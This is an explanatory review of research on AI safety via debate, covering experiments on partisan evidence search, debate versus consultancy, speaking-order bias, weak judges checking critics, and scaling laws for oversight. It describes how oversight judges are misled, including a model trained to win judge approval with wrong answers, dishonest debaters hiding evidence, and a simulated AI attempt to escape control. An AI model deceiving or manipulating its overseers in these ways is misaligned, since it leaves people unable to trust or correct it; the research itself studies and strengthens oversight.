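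Each student had five opportunities to buy facts from the experimenter. The facts cost points, which the students believed were worth money, and each extra fact cost more than the last. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, who were told to advance one man's interests and believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. The others were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled what share of the facts favoured the student's side.

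| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by neutral students | Facts bought by partisans |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Partisans searched significantly harder than neutral students only when most of the facts were against them. They seem to have known that their side was weaker, since students with 25 percent of the facts in their favour estimated the share at 31 percent on average. Someone assigned a weak case may therefore search harder for evidence without believing that the case is strong.

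Neutral students passed on about the same mix of facts they had found, while partisans left out almost everything unfavourable to their side. When the facts split evenly, two opposing partisans gave the judge an even split. When the facts split 25–75, they gave her a split of about 36–64, so the case looked closer than it was. When a partisan faced a neutral student, the mix always shifted towards the partisan's side, for example from 50–50 to 60–40.

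Partisans didn't give the judge more facts. Every kind of pair passed on an average of 18 to 20 different facts, with no reliable differences. The weaker side's extra searching did change the mix of facts that reached the judge.

### Where the tilt comes from

The case can't have looked closer just because both attorneys hid unfavourable facts. If each attorney buys 20 facts and passes on only the favourable ones, the judge gets 5 for the weaker side and 15 for the stronger, which is still a 25–75 split.

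The tilt comes from unequal searching. When partisans believed they faced another partisan, those with the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average and those with the stronger side bought 17.0. If they pass on only what helps them, the weaker side's share of what the judge sees is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 27.5}{0.25 \times 27.5 + 0.75 \times 17.0} \approx 35\%,$$

which is very close to what Lind and colleagues measured. If the stronger side had bought 22.5 facts, as neutral students with a strong side and a partisan opponent did, the share would have been 29 percent. On this arithmetic, roughly half of the tilt comes from the stronger side stopping early, although that difference was not statistically significant.

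These averages come from small groups, with eight students in each when the facts were lopsided. The students worked in separate cubicles without seeing what the other attorney found, and the researchers paired them afterwards. A real opponent might have searched longer after hearing that the other side had found something. Lind and colleagues also measured only what the attorneys passed on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tilt in the evidence would have changed any verdicts.

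### When a zealous search helps

Lind and colleagues argued that the tilt toward the weaker side protects against bad luck in the search. The first facts found may split 25–75 by chance even when the full evidence is evenly balanced. A judge who sees a 36–64 split is then closer to the truth than one who sees 25–75. But they acknowledged that if the full evidence does split 25–75, the tilt makes the stronger case look weaker than it is.

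This protection works in only one direction. If a lopsided case happens to look balanced at first, neither partisan has a special reason to search harder, so the judge still sees an even split. The experiment also couldn't show how often a longer search would help someone with a good case and an unlucky start, because the share of favourable facts stayed the same no matter how many a student bought. In a real investigation, that person could expect to do better by continuing.

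A single fact can also settle the matter, which a count of facts doesn't reflect. If one of 100 available facts would clear the defendant, an attorney who buys 26 at random has a 26 percent chance of finding it, compared with 20 percent for one who buys 20. This better chance of finding a decisive fact is the best argument for making someone defend the weaker side. In the example of the 100 companies, a bookkeeper ordered to attack the accounts has a reason to keep looking at the 4 false sets she would otherwise have let through.

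Organisers can keep much of this benefit and reduce the tilt by giving both debaters the same search budget and making them use all of it. As the example with 20 facts each shows, the judge would then see the right proportions even if both sides hid everything unfavourable. This is easier with AI models than with lawyers, because organisers can control how many documents each model reads. Alternatively, each debater could tell the judge how many documents she searched, since seven helpful facts out of 28 are much weaker support than seven out of nine.

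Giving both sides equal space can hide an imbalance in the evidence. If each debater may present only her five best facts, the judge sees five on each side whether the full evidence splits evenly or 10–90. The judge then has to compare how strong the facts are, because counting them would make every claim look evenly balanced.

### Searching when an attack is likely

A party's willingness to search for evidence also depends on how the other side can challenge what it presents. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled a trial in which the parties pay to look for evidence and can hide some of it but can't lie. In cross-examination, the opponent tries to persuade the judge that a party has withheld something. This sometimes exposes a party that did, but it can also make an honest party look dishonest.

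Suppose a judge would accept the plaintiff's evidence if there were no cross-examination. In the model, allowing cross-examination makes the judge wrongly favour the plaintiff less often and the defendant more often, but the total chance of error for any given evidence stays the same. Because the plaintiff is now less likely to win, she spends less on looking for evidence. The judge therefore has less information and makes more mistakes overall.

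Letting the plaintiff's own lawyer question her again after cross-examination helps because it restores some honest testimony. It also restores some dishonest testimony, but in the model this effect is smaller, and the judge makes fewer errors with the same evidence than without any cross-examination. The plaintiff still searches for less evidence than she would if nobody could attack her testimony, so the net result depends on whether the judge's better use of evidence outweighs the reduced search.

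An assigned opponent must attack even a proponent who has hidden nothing. If the model carries over to debate, a proponent who expects to lose to bad objections has less incentive to collect good evidence, and the chance to reply restores some of that incentive.

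## What the exchange adds: hidden evidence, rebuttals and speaking order

An opponent can change a verdict by producing a fact the judge hadn't seen or by rebutting the other side's argument. She may also gain an advantage just from speaking last. Experimenters can measure how much each of these matters by removing one part of the exchange and leaving the rest alone.

### The first tests on long stories

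The earliest experiments of this kind found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The writers supported each argument with one to three passages from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story, but not read all of it in that time. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, with the chosen passages, or with both the passages and the arguments.

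On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68 percent of the time with the story alone, 73 percent with the passages and 72 percent with both passages and arguments. The passages helped, probably by showing judges where to look, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

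Neither argument referred to the other, so nobody had pointed out a flaw in either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a counter-argument to each side, kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments answered correctly 72 percent of the time, against 75 percent for those who saw only the passages, a difference that was not statistically significant.

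Michael and colleagues then ran debates in which the judge couldn't read the story. Their 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. These are the debates in which judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for consultancy. Michael and colleagues didn't test unaided judges, but in 91 percent of the debates the judge's starting estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, so an unaided judge would have done little better than guessing.

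Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, and measured what judges could do without help.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser with a random side | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% | 93% |

The 89 percent comes from earlier readers who answered a wider set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expected people to score higher on their own set. For model judges, debate closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between judging without the story and judging after reading it. The models date from 2023 and are a poor guide to how well current ones would argue or judge.

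### Quotations that the judge can trust

A judge who can't read the story has no way to tell a true account of it from an invented one. Khan and colleagues therefore told judges to trust only verified quotations, which software had matched word for word with the story. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, quotations showed judges an average of 3.5 percent of the story.

The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the text. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain sabotaged the engine. One debater quotes the captain saying "I cut the fuel line myself". The opponent quotes the next sentence, in which the narrator explains that the captain was lying to protect a boy. No software check would have caught the first quotation, because it matched the text. Finding the missing context took someone who had the text and a reason to look for it.

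A lone adviser defending the wrong answer can leave out that next sentence. Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' mistakes and found that in 74 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. In 67 percent of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations, which was the most common cause.

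Quoting more of the story doesn't make up for the lack of an opponent. The advisers in Michael and colleagues' consultancies revealed 5.8 percent of the story, compared with 3.5 percent in debates, but their judges were less accurate. Debate's advantage seems to come from having two people with opposite assignments choose the passages.

### Results by type of task

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues shows how much of debate's success depends on the hidden text. They compared assigned-side debate with consultancy, with direct judgement and, where there was a source text, with a judge who could read it.

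| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with direct judgement | Debate compared with reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge (3 tasks) | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge | Worse |
| Closed questions (5 tasks) | Better | Mixed | No text |
| Questions about images (1 task) | Better | No clear difference | No text |

On the closed questions, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than alone. So did the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, but that was also the model doing the debating, so it had no stronger party to learn from. The two judges in between are the most relevant to oversight. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and for Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was not significant. (For the images, Kenton and colleagues call debate's lead over consultancy significant in their main text but not in an appendix.)

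Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better by reading the text than by relying on a debate. A judge who has the document and time to read it should do so. Debate is for documents that are too long or technical for the judge to read, or too confidential to share.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also concludes from this line of work that when debaters and judge have the same information, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak model judge directly.

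### Fetching evidence or checking claims

These results don't show whether debate on hidden texts helps the judge by testing arguments or only by supplying the relevant passages. Khan and colleagues ran one version in which the debaters could send only quotations and another in which they could send only arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them easier to follow, but 81 percent of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

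In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues saw this as a reason to doubt that the story questions test what debate is meant to do, which is to expose flaws in an opponent's case. They also doubted that a supervisor of very capable AI would have anything like a quotation checker. One of their own three hidden-text tasks suffers more from the same weakness, because the text was an expert's explanation of the right answer. Carro and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026 and tested judges who lacked expertise rather than access to a document.

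There is still a case for hiding a text from the judge, because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, this leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. A person supervising an AI model that has read a million lines of code is in roughly the same position, since she could follow any ten lines if someone showed her the right ones.

Judges did much worse with the lone adviser, even though it had the same story and the same quotation checker. Assigning sides therefore helps because an opponent told to defend the other answer brings up passages that the first debater would leave out, as the partisan law students did with the facts of the stabbing. But we can infer little from this about disputes in which everyone has the same facts and disagrees about what follows from them. The closed questions, where debate helped little or not at all, are closer to that kind of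 dispute.

When the evidence isn't confined to one text, a citation is the closest substitute for a verified quotation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of COVID-19 claims, instructed debaters to give the source's web address with each piece of highlighted evidence. The judge can use the address to check that the source contains the words, but the source itself may be wrong, a problem that doesn't arise when the question is about what happens in a story.

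### One round or several

Kenton and colleagues cut their 2024 debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on judges' accuracy. The debaters normally wrote at the same time, so in a one-round debate neither could rebut the other. If rebuttals expose flaws, judges should have done better with three rounds.

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained one set of models for one-turn debates and another for two-turn debates, and their judge was equally accurate on both.

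These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests have had mixed results. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used debate to rate the safety of language models' replies. It measured agreement with the correct labels using $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Rounds of debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
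| Agreement ($\kappa$) | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round supplied about three quarters of the total gain. The second and third added a little, and the fourth and fifth slightly reduced the gain. Elasky and colleagues (2026) saw no measurable change when they removed rebuttals, though Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that an extra rebuttal during training helped when the judge was weak.

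One possible reason later rounds add so little is that debaters repeat themselves instead of answering their opponents. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, 35 percent of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3 percent for human debaters. Judges also rated GPT-4 much worse than the humans at engaging with its opponent's arguments.

The judge may also be unable to use a good rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out exactly what was wrong with the other side's reasoning.

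Some evidence suggests that human judges do worse when they stop a debate early. Michael and colleagues let judges end the debate when they liked, with a small points penalty for every extra round. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or straight after changing her mind, so neither debater could answer her final reasoning. They suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that fixes the number of rounds, because a tally of mistakes leaves out how often judges who stopped early were right. But an extra round takes little effort, and it would have helped the board member in the ledger example if she had been about to reject the accounts on hearing of the roofer's duplicate bill.

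### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues tested whether judges do better when they can question the debaters about whatever they are unsure of. Human judges who could comment after each round were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript. Model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate. Because of these results, Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their 2024 debates.

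This surprised Khan and colleagues, but a debater has no duty to answer helpfully. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* told its debaters to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their own argument. And when there is an opponent, the opponent has already asked the most damaging questions. In consultancy, where there is no opponent, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate over the rounds of questioning.

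Barnes and Christiano proposed a stronger kind of questioning, *cross-examination*, which is possible only with AI debaters. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it, a debater may at any point have its opponent's memory of the debate erased and ask whether a statement is true. The answer then binds the opponent in the main debate. Suppose the accountant in the ledger example were an AI model. The bookkeeper could ask a copy of it that knew nothing of the dispute whether the roofer worked in both March and April. The copy couldn't shape its answer to fit the original's case, because it wouldn't know that case.

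In theory this extends what a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. It doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments, because a copy that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reveal it.

### The last word

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer everything the first has said, and the second speaker's final speech goes unanswered. Carro and colleagues looked for this advantage in their 2025 debates about moral dilemmas, collecting 290 verdicts on debates with alternating speeches for each of six pairs of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 128 to 162 of the 290 verdicts 95% of the time. In five pairs, the second speaker won far more than that. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest, where the difference in skill may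 have outweighed the effect of order.

Kenton and colleagues had compared alternating with simultaneous speeches in 2024 and found no significant difference, and they concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. But they measured the judge's accuracy, whereas Carro and colleagues counted the second speaker's wins. Let $a$ be the share of verdicts that are right when the true side speaks second, and $b$ the share that are right when it speaks first. If each order is equally common,

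$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{second speaker's win rate} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}.$$

Suppose a judge is right 75 percent of the time when the debaters speak simultaneously. When they alternate, she is right 85 percent of the time if the debater defending the truth speaks second and 65 percent if that debater speaks first. Her average accuracy is still 75 percent, but the second speaker now wins 60 percent of the debates. Comparing average accuracy would not reveal this advantage, so the two findings may not conflict.

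The questions also differed. Kenton and colleagues used questions with right answers, where a judge can rely on her own knowledge or a verified passage. She has less to rely on when judging a moral dilemma, so the last speech may influence her more.

The way Carro and colleagues allocated sides may have widened the gap. The models often picked a side to please the judge described to them, but the real judge wasn't playing that character and was told to be objective. If the model that chose also spoke first, it would often have been defending the side less attractive to the real judge.

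Other evidence suggests that some model judges do favour the last speaker. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates between members of the public. They chose the debates so that the last speaker had won the audience's vote in exactly half. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker about 64 percent of the time. Both models are long out of date, and Liu, Liu and He warned that later ones might not share the bias.

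### People and discussion groups

Human judges may instead favor the side that speaks first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't seen. Each side described the scene, then accused a suspect, then replied to the other. In most debates, one side used a deliberate rhetorical trick. Overall, 61 percent of people chose the side that spoke first. Among the 72 people whose debate had no trick, 71 percent did. Judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second.

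That gap is large, but the experiment used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If the innocent suspect happened to look guiltier in the second pair, the same gap would appear without any effect of order. Running each story in both orders would show whether order caused the gap.

In discussions without a judge, speaking first also seems to help. *When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong model in a group with two weaker ones. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence on the majority's final answer, and the group was more accurate. The later speakers had seen its answer before giving their own. Having the last word before a judge works differently, because the judge hears everything before deciding.

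The effect of speaking order may fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models discussed topics such as abortion and gun violence in all six possible orders. At the start, all three expressed more right-leaning attitudes if the model playing a Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning ones if the model playing a Democrat did. By the closing remarks, speaking order made little difference.

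### Ways to even out the order

With simultaneous speeches, neither debater sees the other's latest argument before writing her own. Both can reply in the next round, but both final speeches go unanswered. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous speeches only for opening statements, then had the debaters alternate. They also held back each round's speeches until both were ready, because debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer and the judge could have guessed the wrong side from the delay.

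Even when debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads their speeches in some order, and model judges often favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Khan and colleagues had their model judges decide every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order gave the same average accuracy with half as many judgements.

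Randomising the speaking order works for an experiment with hundreds of questions, since the errors in each direction cancel, but it doesn't help a board that wants a verdict on one set of accounts. In that case the organisers need to have the debate judged in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they know the arguments didn't decide it.

When speeches alternate, organisers can't just swap their order on the page, because the second speaker's words answer the first's. They have to hold a new debate with the other side opening, or give the first speaker a closing reply. In the ledger example, the accountant used such a reply to answer the bookkeeper's charge of double billing. But this gives the proponent the last word, and a dishonest accountant could use it to produce a new document that the bookkeeper never gets to examine. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues dealt with this by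 forbidding new evidence in the rebuttals. In the ledger debate, that rule would have excluded the two invoices that cleared the accountant, so the organisers would need to allow them and give the bookkeeper a chance to answer.

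## Whether a weaker judge can check what it is told

A judge who hears an objection can check it or decide how far to trust the debater who made it. In the ledger example, the board member looked at the roofer's two invoices, so it mattered little whether she thought the accountant was honest. If she had gone by how confident he sounded, she would have been relying on his *testimony*.

A judge can benefit from copying an opponent who is free to agree. If the opponent is right about 90 percent of claims, the judge will be too, but will also make all of the opponent's mistakes. An opponent assigned to disagree objects whether or not the claim is true, so the judge must be able to check the objections.

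### A program that fails on zero

In one debate from Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a model had written a short program for a programming contest. The program takes a number $n$, sets $m$ to 1, doubles $m$ while $m$ is below $n$, and prints $4m$. The critic objected that the program fails when $n$ is 0, where the right answer is 1.

The judge could check this in a few seconds. When $n$ is 0, $m$ is never below $n$, so $m$ stays at 1 and the program prints 4. The critic wrongly said the program would print 0, but anyone who tries the input will see that the program still fails.

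The judge, a small model called gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The code has no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

Checking also protects a judge from bad objections. In another debate, the critic worked through a correct program, left out a step that updates a variable, and reported that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the mistake, so a judge who trusted the critic without checking would reject a correct program.

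A good objection also saves the judge work, because it shows her where to look. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a model's reply as evidence only when a person carries out a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. One of their examples is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. Suppose the schedule has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one. A judge who picks requirements at random has to check 950 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the broken one. If she also wrongly marks one requirement in 1,000 as broken, and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a schedule with no clashes passes 950 checks only 39 percent of the time. If an opponent can name the clash, she has to check only that one requirement.

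### When a critic helped

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic was free to agree, so no model had to defend a false claim. The baseline was open consultancy.

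They scored the judges by *macro-F1*. Let $A$ be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, $R$ the number of wrong answers that it rejects, and $E$ the number of errors of both kinds. Then

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2A}{2A+E} + \frac{2R}{2R+E}\right).$$

The first fraction measures how well the judge recognises right answers, and the second how well it recognises wrong ones. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75 percent but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because the second fraction is zero. A judge that accepts 70 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 85 percent and a macro-F1 of 0.78.

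*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
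| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the first three rows, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points. In the next two, debate made no clear difference, but the tests could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

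The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Wrong acceptances fell from 18.3 to 8.3 percent of all verdicts for the Gemini judge, from 27.7 to 18.5 percent for Opus, and from 16.0 to 8.7 percent for Qwen. About 26 percent of the Qwen programs were wrong, so that judge went from accepting roughly 60 percent of the wrong programs to a third.

Rebuttals made little difference. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94 to 99 percent of the questions. The judge already had the answer and the objection, which were all it needed to make the check. The board member in the ledger example, by contrast, needed the accountant's reply because it brought in invoices she hadn't seen.

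### Checking or copying

Elasky and colleagues concluded that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two code pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than a judge who saw only the answer. The critics in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone doesn't predict whether debate will help.

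To test the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and noted whether the judge had done any of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the pairings that benefited, judges did so in at least 88 percent of cases under both consultancy and full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of cases under consultancy but only 31 percent under debate, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67 to 53 percent. Having a critic seems to have made these two judges check less.

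Both conditions held in three of the pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether debate needs both. Debate may just need more capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits five pairings. No person had checked Claude's ratings.

There are also signs that the successful judges partly copied the critic. After a debate, their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, which is what copying would produce. In the June update, the Qwen3.5-35B judge labelled 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from "rubber stamping". But a judge that always copied the critic would have scored 100% and 0%, so this one rejected a fair number of the critic's mistakes, even though the questions that fool a critic are probably harder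 than average.

With assigned sides, only the part of the gain that came from checking would remain, so it matters how much came from copying. Nobody has separated the two parts.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model on the code problems, the score after debates stayed at about 84, but the score under consultancy rose from 69 to 81. Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simpler instructions for the original judge cut the lead to 7.3 points. The original instructions to distrust the adviser had led it to reject correct programs. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for that pairing.

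### What the mathematics results change

With mathematics included, debate beat open consultancy in five of the eight rows. But in all three mathematics rows, judges did worse after hearing an adviser defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate scored 6.4 points higher than consultancy but no higher than the answer alone. For the stronger Qwen pairing, debate led consultancy by 15.5 points but the answer alone by only 4.9. Much of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics therefore reflects how far the adviser's speeches lowered judges' scores under consultancy. On code and logic, debate beat the answer alone by a wider margin, 15 to 19 points in the three pairings that benefited.

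A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the comments on the update. The first was that macro-F1 can favour a judge that splits its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that guessing judges with the same leanings would have differed by about one point on the code problems. They also recalculated the results with Youden's $J$, the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus one. It is zero for any judge who guesses. Debate's lead remained significant in all five rows. Debate led in plain accuracy by about 11 points on logic, 8 on code, and 2.5 and 5 on mathematics.

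The second objection was that a critic who is allowed to agree is just part of a better grading system, and that oversight research needs to test adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Their results therefore show what an independent checker adds, but provide much less evidence about an opponent told to attack.

### Judges who answer first

A judge can avoid depending on anyone's testimony by solving the problem before considering the proposed answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics, without any debate, using wrong answers from a model trained to win the judge's approval. When told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2 percent, although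 it could see the proposed answer throughout. This test had only 128 questions, and the 1.2 percent was a single answer. On the full set of 1,319 questions, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer did about as well.

A judge that works independently and accepts only answers that match its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Zhou's judge solved 93 percent of the problems, so it should wrongly accept at most about 7 percent. Under the first instruction it wrongly accepted 71.9 percent, which shows that it wasn't really recomputing the answers, whatever it wrote.

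Having the judge answer first works only if it can do the task, but debate is meant to help judges that can't. Zhou found that answering first made a very small model a worse judge of code, because most of its own programs were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash alone solved only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles, while the stronger Gemini solved 62.5 percent. If Flash had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected at least four fifths of the correct ones. After debates, it rejected no correct answers but accepted some wrong ones.

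Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found that even a strong judge can rate faulty programs highly. A search procedure produced 96 programs per run and kept those that scored best on some visible tests and with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed which programs worked. On a task about merging overlapping intervals, 90 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own solution first, none did. On a task about reading durations, writing a solution first raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong and programs with the same fault looked right to it.

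Before the judge began answering first, it had found the faulty line in the interval program and praised it. The line merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge took the task to require this. An opponent would have had to show that the judge had misread the task. Supplying that input wouldn't have helped, because the judge had already worked out what the program did with it.

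Gozel suggests having the judge solve a few tasks beforehand and marking its solutions with tests it hasn't seen. This check cost pennies and predicted where answering first would help. Its results also showed that a bigger model isn't always a safer judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task three times out of three, while Opus solved it one time in three. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

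### Letting the experts settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* criticises debate for always leaving the judge with a dispute. Debaters with fixed positions can't concede, so a judge who understands less than either of them has to settle a question they couldn't. The paper proposes having two experts look for the source of their disagreement instead. In each of up to five rounds, each expert can keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

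The experiments used 620 questions on which two models had given different answers and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over both pairs and both judges, and the stronger expert's own accuracy for comparison.

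| Questions | Debate | Two experts, no exchange | Resolving the disagreement | Stronger expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 57% | 56% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 52% | 59% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 55% | 49% | 62% |
| Average | 49% | 57% | 62% | 65% |

The criticism is reasonable for judges this weak. Choosing between the two experts' answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate was no better than that on average, and it was worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

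But the judge rarely decided the outcome. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. The 62 percent therefore almost entirely reflects the experts' own accuracy after talking to each other. Organisers who knew which expert was stronger would have got slightly better results by asking only that expert.

A concession also doesn't always mean that the better argument won. Based on the published counts, GPT-4o gave up its answer in 86 percent of turns when it was right and 87 percent when it was wrong, so its concessions gave almost no indication of which answer was right. Kimi K2 conceded more selectively, in 27 percent of turns when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. When the experts settle on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap", the judge no longer hears anyone defend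 the right one. If a debater can't concede, the judge at least still hears that defense.

The method also assumes that both experts are honest. The paper argues that dishonest experts would harm debate just as much, but an honest debater can keep exposing a dishonest one, whereas an honest expert in a discussion might be persuaded. With stronger judges, debate beat the alternative by about 3 to 4 points on the one pair of experts tested. The criticism also applies only to debates with fixed positions. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic could agree, and the judge still had an answer to check.

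### How success changes with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and fitted separate ratings for judging and debating. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judging ratings rose with general ability but debating ratings stayed level. More able debaters argued better for both answers, so neither answer gained an advantage.

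They then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding hidden faults in code and 9.4 percent for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control. A judge who tosses a coin would succeed in half of debates but almost never win the other games, so the result for debate is barely better than chance. All four estimates fell further as the gap widened. They are extrapolated from fitted curves and assume that the debaters don't collude.

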